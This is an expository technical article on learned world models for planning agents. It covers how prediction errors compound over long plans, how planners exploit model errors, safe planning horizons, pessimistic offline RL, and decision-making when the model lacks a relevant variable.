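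These tasks were short, and Assran and colleagues helped the robot with each pick-and-place task by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They switched between the pictures after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. They note that prediction errors accumulate over longer plans, and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

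### Predicting the next state in words

A language model can serve as a world model when the environment consists of text. Given an action such as opening a drawer, the model predicts what the agent would see next and whether the task is complete. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded GPT-4o's successes and failures in simulated environments, then fine-tuned two much smaller open models on these recordings to predict how the environments would respond.

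In ALFWorld, a household simulation, the two fine-tuned models predicted the exact next state 99.87% and 99.71% of the time. The best model without fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 77% with three examples in its prompt. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the fine-tuned models scored 79% and 77%. The ALFWorld figures are high partly because the predictors received a full description of the starting state, which can include things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

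High accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee a usable simulator, so Li and colleagues also had agents carry out whole tasks inside the learned simulators, then replayed the same actions in the original environments. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's usual success rate. In ALFWorld, this ratio averaged 0.96 for one simulator and 0.98 for the other. In WebShop, the averages were 0.67 and 0.76, and individual agents ranged from 0 to 1.01. The agent with a ratio of 0 was GPT-4o-mini, which completed only 6% of tasks in the original WebShop, so a few failures change its ratio a lot.

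If errors were independent, a simulator with 79% accuracy would get ten steps in a row exactly right only about 10% of the time. The ratios are much higher than that, so many of the errors were probably harmless. The most damaging ones concerned search results, which depend on what the shop has in stock. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

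The simulators were also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o. In SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, training on recordings of four different agents raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75.

An agent can consult such a simulator before acting or learn from it in advance. In SciWorld, agents trained on 1,000 successful simulated sequences did about as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones. Agents that first learned to predict their environment also had higher success rates after reinforcement learning.

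### Accurate predictions and bad plans

V-JEPA 2's planner measures how close a state is to the goal by how similar their representations are. This can make a plan fail even when the model's predictions are perfectly accurate. Suppose a robot stands on one side of a wall and the goal picture shows it on the other side. A plan that brings the robot right up to the wall may score very well, although the robot would have to turn back and go around it.

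*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in LeWorldModel, a small JEPA-style model that plans by distance to a goal image. The paper makes two changes to the model's training. The original model learned to predict one step at a time from real data, but the planner feeds it its own predictions over many steps, so the first change trains it to do that as well. The second trains it to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within h steps. If a recording gets from the first state to the second in Δ steps, the correct answer is yes for h ≥ Δ and no for smaller h. Because the answer for the same pair of states depends on h, the model can't just learn which states appear in the same recording.

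A planner can also use these estimates by favouring plans that pass through states from which the goal seems reachable in the remaining steps. The table shows percentage success rates on two navigation tasks.

| Version of LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| More training with the original objective | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| Multi-step prediction only | 86.4 | 69.6 |
| Reachability only | 92.4 | 60.0 |
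| Both | 93.2 | 74.8 |
| Both, and the planner also uses reachability | 98.0 | 83.6 |

The original model succeeded in 50.4% of Wall episodes before the extra training, so more of the same training barely helped. The full correction also brought smaller gains on two of the three other tasks, but none on Push-T, where the original model already succeeded about 91% of the time.

These results measure planning success, so they don't show directly how well the original model predicted. On Wall, multi-step prediction helped more than reachability training, which suggests that inaccurate long-range predictions were part of the problem. But reachability training helped on both tasks without changing the one-step prediction objective, which is good evidence that the geometry of the representation matters too. A different representation may also be enough for planning to succeed on Wall. DINO-WM,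 which uses a larger image encoder pretrained on other data, has a reported success rate of 96% there, although it takes far longer to score candidate plans.

The reachability labels depend on the routes in the recordings, so if every recorded route to a goal is a detour, the model learns to overestimate the distance to that goal.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

All these designs contain a separate predictor. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment in some form, even if its designers didn't include one.

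The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal its chance of success is at least (1−δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

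The proof works by offering the agent pairs of goals and observing which one it chooses. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, sets out this argument particularly clearly. Suppose that a plank stays upright 70% of the time when the robot lets go of it, and we want to recover this number from the robot's choices. We offer it two ways to succeed:

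- Press a green button first, and then have the plank stay upright in at most k of 20 attempts.
- Press a red button first, and then have it stay upright in more than k of 20 attempts.

With k = 13, the red option has a 61% chance of success and the green one 39%, so a perfect agent presses red. With k = 14, the green option has a 58% chance, so the agent presses green. The switch at 14 gives an estimate of 14/20, or 0.7. We only need to see which button the robot presses first for each k, and never have to watch it handle a plank.

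An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but the theorem limits the resulting error. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then

$$\bigl|\hat P - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent's failure rate, δ, is 0.9, this limit rises to about 0.2, though competence at longer goals would lower it again. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard and still know almost nothing about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

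Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals don't need such a model. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal that it must achieve at the next step, we can't infer any useful limits on the transition probabilities from its choices.

The procedure was tested on less competent agents, trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment is tiny. The procedure also needs a separate series of choices for every combination of state, action and next state, and a workshop would have an enormous number of these combinations.

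Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The error still shrinks as the goals get longer, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons has at least half the best achievable chance of success, yet its choices provide no information. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents, replacing the counts with unbroken runs, such as the plank staying upright r times in a row or falling s times in a row. This greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be competent at, and the error shrinks faster.

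The result also holds when the agent can't see the full state, but it is less impressive than it sounds. The goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. After the first button press, moving at random is an optimal strategy, because the agent has unlimited time and will eventually make all 20 attempts. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking longer. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the hidden environment.

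### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends heavily on the range of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy that is optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about its environment, and tries to measure how much it contains. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of the required competence, a model that differs from the real environment can fit the agent's policy equally well, so the policy alone can't show which model is right. The paper still derives guarantees for particular transitions where the agent is close to optimal. So the good recovery in the 20-state experiment may not carry over to other agents that are competent only on average.

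The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible actions such as ruining a table in a workshop. It doesn't cover changing environments either. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a new environment requires causal knowledge that an agent can lack even if it is optimal for every goal in the old one.

The theorem doesn't show how the agent computes its choices. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy it, and the transition probabilities could be worked out from that table, but looking up an entry involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They still see the result as a reason to build explicit models, since a general agent has to learn the same information anyway. That is a reasonable engineering argument,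 especially as a separate model can be inspected and reused with a new reward, but it doesn't show that a general agent needs a separate predictor.

### Planning-like behaviour without a trained model

Agents trained without a world model sometimes behave as if they were planning. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies such agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only its surroundings and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Patches of food run out and refill slowly, and after each death the agent starts again in a new landscape. The agent is a recurrent network, which keeps a kind of memory in a hidden state passed from step to step. Its training included an objective for tracking its own position but none for predicting the environment.

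In an article of the same name, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that the agents first explored a new landscape in loops that returned to the starting point, and later travelled more directly between known patches of food. The agents tended to go back to patches that they had visited recently or that had yielded more food. The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's future position from its hidden state, and its predictions were highly accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

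Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of planning, but they acknowledge that behaviour alone can't settle the question. An agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding afresh at every step from memory, or applying a simple rule. The decoder only partly distinguishes between these possibilities. If an agent has settled on a patch and always walks straight to its target, its position 50 steps later is easy to predict, even if it never compared routes. The position-tracking objective also trains the network to represent where the agent is, which makes decoding easier.

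The theorem can't settle the question either, because these agents pursue a single reward and see only part of their environment. A more direct test would be to change the hidden state to encode a different destination or a blocked path, and see whether the agent changes its route. Interpretability researchers already use such interventions to check whether a representation inside a network affects the network's behavior.

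## What happens to plans when the model is slightly wrong

A world model can predict single steps almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to a long plan. One reason is that errors compound. Each prediction in a simulated path is the starting point for the next, so if the model wrongly predicts that a plank stays upright, all its later predictions are about a workshop with a standing plank. The other reason is that a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return, which is often one that the model overrates.

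### How errors grow along a path

Suppose the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at every step. This share is the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities, written δ, so here δ = 0.01. After one step, the predicted and true distributions over states overlap by at least 99%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves that each further step keeps at least 99% of the remaining overlap. After t steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1−δ)^t, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

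The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, turns errors of this kind into a limit on the error in a policy's value. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and its transition error is at most δ everywhere, then for every policy π and state s

$$\bigl|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\bigr| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

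Here V is the true value and V̂ is the value in the model. The first term adds up the reward errors over the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The second contains the square of the horizon, because a wrong state affects every later reward. With exact rewards, δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 10 steps, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is 99 out of 100, which is too loose to be of much use.

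The lemma is too gloomy about long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr track the overlap instead and get

$$\bigl|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\bigr| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

For the 100-step horizon, this limit on the error is about 50 instead of 99. No general limit can be lower, because the error is exactly this large in one constructed case.

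These formulas compare one policy's value in the model and in the real environment, but a planner also has to choose a policy. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the limit, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by the full limit. In the 100-step example, that allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

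Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* that if the planner knows the true dynamics exactly, its policy approaches the best one as it plans more steps ahead.

### Why a planner finds the errors

Even when a model's errors average out to zero, a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted value will tend to overrate it, and the overestimate grows with the number of plans compared. Suppose that many plans are equally good, and that the model's errors about their values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Using the same model, the planner will overrate its choice by about 1.5 on average if it compares 10 plans, 2.5 if it compares 100, and 3.9 if it compares 10,000.

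Errors in learned models are usually less random than this, and tend to be largest where data are scarce. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which an agent can walk to the goal in seven steps. The model contains a faulty transition that lets the agent pass through a wall and arrive in three, so the planner prefers that route. Preferring a policy that is better in the model but worse in reality is called model exploitation.

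Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. They trained a model on 40,000 recorded episodes, then optimised policies inside it, using neural networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks earned higher returns in the model, but performance in the real game got worse beyond about 250 units. The larger networks evidently optimised well enough to fit their behaviour to the model's mistakes.

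### When two models rank policies differently

We might hope that a sufficiently good model would avoid exploitation altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this is essentially impossible when the planner can choose from a rich set of policies. The paper defines exploitation by reversed rankings. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π when the world follows the transition model T. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

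$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If T is the real workshop and T′ is the robot's model of it, the robot would prefer π′ even though π is actually better. This definition depends only on how the model ranks policies, so a model that halves the return of every policy is harmless, while a far more accurate one may not be.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable. A model is trivial if all policies have the same return in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. So if the true and learned models both distinguish between policies, the learned model either matches the true ranking exactly or reverses the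 order of at least two policies.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. In any finite MDP, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it varies smoothly, and each policy has a direction of change that raises it fastest. If this direction differs between the two models at some policy in the open subset, then some small change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that change give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout the open subset. Because the returns are ratios of polynomials, this agreement extends to all policies, which makes the two models equivalent.

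The reversals also affect near-optimal policies. Changing a policy very slightly changes its return very slightly, so the set of policies whose return is within some margin of the best contains an open subset, however small the margin, and the theorem applies. The theorem also covers policies that are almost deterministic, and the same argument yields an earlier theorem about reward hacking.

A planner choosing from a finite list of policies, such as ten hand-written cleaning routines, can sometimes avoid reversals, but the paper finds no general conditions that guarantee this.

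The theorem covers reversals of any size, so two policies can differ by only a millionth of a point in each model and still count. It also doesn't imply that the planner ends up with a bad policy, since two exploitable models can agree on the best policy and disagree only about lower-ranked ones. The theorem is therefore a weaker result about danger than its title suggests, and the part of the paper that measures how large a reversal can be is more useful.

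### The safe horizon

The paper calls two models ε-exploitable if they reverse a pair of policies and the difference in return exceeds ε in both. With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of ε = 1 means accepting reversals worth up to one step of maximum reward. No reversal can exceed the tolerance if the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

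where δ is again the largest transition error in any state. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. For δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the horizon is 101 steps. A model that is a hundred times more accurate therefore allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 4 |
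|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 22.6 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 65.8 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 202.5 |

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's limit. If a policy's value can differ by at most B between the two models, a reversal can't exceed B in both, so the safe horizon is where B equals the tolerance. For a tolerance of 1, the simpler rule of keeping the horizon below √(ε/δ) gives nearly the same answers, 10 steps and 100 steps.

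A small example shows that the formula can't be improved in general. Suppose the robot can store solvent in one of two cabinets and earns 1 for every step without a fire. One cabinet is safe. The other has a 1% chance per step of starting a fire that ends all future reward, and the model swaps the two. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe cabinet is worth 11 and the dangerous one 10, so the robot loses 1 by choosing the wrong cabinet. With a horizon of 101 steps, it loses 50.5 out of 101 from the same 1% error.

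Most models produce smaller reversals than this worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10, where the formula allows reversals of up to 8.5 and 8.8. The actual reversals were 4.35 and 0.66, and the model with the larger error had the smaller reversal. So δ is a poor predictor of the harm in a particular case.

δ is also hard to measure, because it is the error for the worst state and action. For instance, the simulator that predicted 99.87% of household states correctly has a low average error, but it could be completely wrong about one rare action, which would make δ 1. With Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps, the error in every state would have to be at most one in 110,000 to keep reversals below 1. Such systems work without this guarantee, which wouldn't strictly apply to them anyway, because the theorems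 cover only finite MDPs in which the agent sees the full state.

### Looking less far ahead than the task requires

There is another catch in the safe horizon. A robot with an effective horizon of 11 minutes may rank its plans correctly by their consequences over roughly the next 11 minutes, while its owner cares about next year. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the two. The task comes with a discount factor γ_eval, which they use to judge the result, and the planner may use a smaller γ to choose its policy. They prove that when the planner estimates its model from n samples of each action in each state, its loss compared with the best policy is, with probability at least 1−p, no more than

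$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{max} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition model. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The best γ therefore usually lies between 0 and γ_eval, and increases with more data.

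The count |Π_γ| links this to overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a flexible model trained on few examples fits their noise. With γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal (assuming no ties), so errors about what happens next have no effect. As γ grows, more policies can be optimal. For 10 states and 2 actions, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, one is more likely to look good by accident, which Arumugam and colleagues call planner overfitting.

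Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random MDPs of this size, with γ_eval = 0.99. They estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions, planned with different discount factors, and measured the loss in the true MDP. As γ increased, the loss first fell and then rose. The best γ was higher with more data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with 100 for γ_eval.

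The same pattern appeared when the planner had an exact simulator but too little time to use it. A small sample of possible futures is an inaccurate model, even if each sample is correct. In RockSample, a task in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, a version of MCTS ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

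Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped curve for the discount factor, then found nearly its mirror image when they made the planner assume it would act at random some fraction of the time. This assumption makes it harder to rely on a precise sequence of faulty predictions. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the model improved. They found a third version of the curve when they varied the number of hidden units in the Lunar Lander policies. They explain all three curves with a general inequality, in which the loss is at most the value lost by restricting the policies plus twice the largest value error among the policies that remain.

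The formula is too loose for choosing γ. For the random MDPs, Arumugam and colleagues calculated that following it would mean ignoring the future completely below 50,000 samples and using the full horizon above 900,000. In the experiments, intermediate horizons already helped with a few dozen short sequences. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest cross-validation, which estimates a model from part of the data, plans in it with several values of γ, and scores the resulting policies in a model estimated from the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, although the scores are biased when data are scarce.

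How much a short horizon worsens a plan also depends on the task. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, refine the analysis to account for how strongly actions affect later states and how much the value differs between states. If a shop's recommendation today doesn't affect what a customer wants tomorrow, planning one step ahead works as well as planning further. They also find support for shorter horizons when the agent can't see the full state. By contrast, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, study an agent that can plan further ahead as it faces a series of related tasks, because pooling data across them gives it a better model of each new one.

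### Short simulations and overrated endings

A planner can also keep a high discount factor but cut its simulations short and estimate the rest of the return with a value function. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among the common remedies for compounding error. Two other ways to limit its effects are to start simulations from recorded states, as Dreamer 4 does, and to replan after every real action, as V-JEPA 2's planner does. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Its predicted and actual returns differed little on Acrobot, the pendulum task. That is only one task, and accurate predictions for the chosen policy don't show that the planner rejected the right alternatives.

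Short simulations have a price, which Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, explain with a simple sum. They study offline learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of recordings. The estimated return of an H-step simulation is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_j + \gamma^H \hat Q$$

where r̂_j is the predicted reward at step j and Q̂ is the value function's estimate of everything afterwards. Value functions tend to overrate actions that are missing from the recordings. With γ = 0.99, a 5-step simulation gives Q̂ a weight of 0.95, so nearly all of its error remains. After 256 steps the weight is 0.08.

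The program NEUBAY uses long simulations, usually 64 to 512 steps. It trains a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same data and stops a simulation where their predictions differ too much. Versions with short simulations failed because of severe overestimation. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY roughly matched the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven.

This does not contradict Jiang and colleagues' result, because the two concern different ways of shortening a plan. Their planner ignored later rewards, which also removed the errors in predicting them. A short simulation with a value function at the end still counts those rewards, but replaces the model's errors with the value function's. Which errors are worse depends on the data, so a fixed simulation length is unlikely to suit every state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019)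 proposed learning how much model error accumulates around each state and setting the horizon accordingly, which made policy learning more efficient than the comparison methods did.

### Pessimism where data are thin

A planner can treat the edge of the data as dangerous instead of merely ending a simulation there. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) does this for offline learning. The method learns a model from the recordings, then divides all combinations of state and action into known ones, where it can guarantee that the model's error is small, and unknown ones. It changes the model so that every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which brings a large penalty at each step. It then plans in this altered model.

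The planner can no longer gain from errors in the unknown region, because every path into it ends in a penalty. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the altered model is at most its real return plus a small error, so a policy that does well in the model will do at least nearly as well in the real environment. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction, but ends the simulation without the penalty.

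The guarantee has a cost when the best policy itself needs unknown actions. Even with unlimited recordings of the same kind, MOReL's loss can be as large as

$$\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{T}\bigr]$$

where T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest conceivable loss is 200. A best policy that first leaves the known region at step 500 limits the loss to 1.3, but one that leaves it at step 10 allows a loss of 181. MuZero's policy prior, which keeps the search near familiar actions, involves a similar trade.

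Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of pessimism with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings contain only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays it forever. An agent that plans for the average over all plausible models tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. In their larger experiments, planning for the average also did best when the recorded behaviour was poor. Pessimism is more useful when the recordings already show good behaviour.

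Experimenting on the slot machines is cheap, however, since a bad pull costs one coin and the agent has 100 pulls. In the workshop, trying an unknown solvent on a varnished table might ruin it. The case for pessimism is strongest when a wrong guess does lasting damage and the recordings contain an acceptable alternative.

Every method of this kind needs a threshold for trusting the model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, notes that a strict threshold throws away useful simulated experience, while a loose one lets in states the model can't predict. It treats how to set the threshold as an open problem.

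### Repairing the model

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting the faulty predictions instead of avoiding them. People can easily see that a simulated robot has passed through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. The researchers show a person two simulated paths, ask which is more physically realistic, and adjust the model to make the preferred path more probable. If they asked which path better reaches the goal, the person might choose the one through the wall and so reinforce the exploitation of the faulty prediction.

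Each comparison carries little information, so learning a model from comparisons alone took about a million labels to match one learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore concentrates its labels on states where an ensemble's predictions differ. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 labels raised the share of transitions that a pretrained model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for labels spread evenly. In a 20-by-20 maze, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

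These results are encouraging for a small budget, but they measure prediction, not whether plans improved, and a planner can exploit even one remaining error, such as a hole in a wall. The labels also came from a program that knew the true rules, whereas human labelers would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations, so subtler errors, such as the wrong drying time for a glue, would probably remain.

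RENEW, like NEUBAY, uses disagreement within an ensemble to find where the model is unreliable. Disagreement is a good warning when the members have seen too few examples and generalize from them differently. It fails when they all make the same mistake, which can happen when none of them receives a relevant variable.

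## Acting when the model lacks the relevant variables

Rags soaked in linseed oil give off heat as the oil dries, and a heap of them in a bin can catch fire. A workshop robot might account for this risk but put it at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand, an error that more data would correct. But the robot's model might have no variable for the temperature of a rag that nobody has heated, in which case it can't assign the danger any probability. Every model in an ensemble with the same gap would choose the bin as the right place for the rags.

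### Small and large worlds

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out the theory that most later work on rational choice builds on. In this theory, an agent lists the possible states of the world, and each act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage proved that if the agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it gave each state a probability and each consequence a utility (a number for how good it is), and chose the act with the highest average utility.

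The theory can handle some kinds of ignorance. Savage imagined a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the list of states can include both answers. This works for any question the cook can ask. A robot can do the same for a container that may hold solvent or water, but it can't list states that differ in a variable its model lacks.

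Savage restricted his decision theory to small worlds, and Binmore (2017) recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage considered it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if you can always work out the possible consequences of a decision before making it, and large if you can't work out some of them until they arise. Savage had no general rule for choosing a suitable small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement.

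Savage's conditions require an agent's beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily accurate. To form beliefs worth having, the agent must imagine all the evidence it might receive, check what it would then believe, and revise its first impressions until they are all consistent. It can then safely use Bayes' rule, because it has already thought through every case. In a large world, the agent can't think through every case in advance. When something happens that it never considered, it should rethink its beliefs, and it may reasonably reverse its judgment of which of two possibilities is more likely, even where Bayes' rule would keep their order. Binmore still regards Bayesian decision theory as a good modelling tool, and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational method everywhere.

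### Making room for a new possibility

Economists study missing possibilities as "unawareness". *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) constructs the list of states from the acts and consequences that an agent knows about. Suppose the robot can put the oily rags in the bin or hang them on a line, and knows of two consequences, a tidy workshop and a cluttered one. A state specifies the consequence of each act, so there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence, fire, raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead, such as soaking the rags in water, would split each of the four original states in two.

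Bayes' rule can't make this change, because it only redistributes probability among states already on the list and never raises a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø start with assumptions about how choices before and after a discovery relate, and derive a rule for extending beliefs. The agent takes probability from the old states in proportion to what they had and gives it to the new ones. If three old states had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new states receive 0.2 in total, the old ones fall to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, so the first is still twice as likely as the second.

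The rule also covers connections that the agent thought impossible. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors were familiar with both standing water and yellow fever, but didn't know that one helped spread the other.

However, the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get, so the 0.2 above is arbitrary. Keeping the old ratios is also a strong assumption, because a discovery often carries information about the old possibilities too. Binmore's point about changes of mind also applies here.

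The agents in this first model also believe after every surprise that their list is complete. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct this by adding a consequence that means "none of the above". With two acts and two known consequences there are again nine states, but the agent can fully describe only four of them. If it discovers one new consequence, there are 16 states, of which it can fully describe nine, so the number of partly unknown states rises from five to seven. The agent's sense of ignorance may grow or shrink after a discovery. For example, each new region that explorers mapped left fewer regions to find, but the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions that nobody had asked before.

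The agent also assigns a utility to the unknown, which can be set low to discourage actions with unforeseen outcomes or high to encourage them. A robot with a low utility for the unknown would avoid mixing two unlabelled liquids. This caution is useful, but the robot can't plan beyond "none of the above" because its model doesn't predict what would follow.

### A planner that considers every computable world

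AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, seems to avoid the problem by starting with every possibility that a computer could simulate. It is a mathematical ideal, not a program that anyone could run. At step t, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_t+\dots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

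Here U is a universal computer, and each program q is a candidate world that turns the agent's actions a into observations o and rewards r. The last sum covers all programs that reproduce everything observed so far together with one imagined future. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The rest of the formula works like the Bellman equation, up to a final step m. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward over all computable worlds that fit its experience, giving simpler worlds more weight.

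Some of these programs simulate a workshop in which oily rags heat themselves. AIXI gives them some weight from the start, so it never has to add a variable. It also learns fast. A theorem by Ray Solomonoff covers the prediction of yes-or-no observations from a computable source. Over an infinite sequence, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. If the program has 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most about 350. But the bound applies only to the observations that arrive, and doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for actions that the agent never tries.

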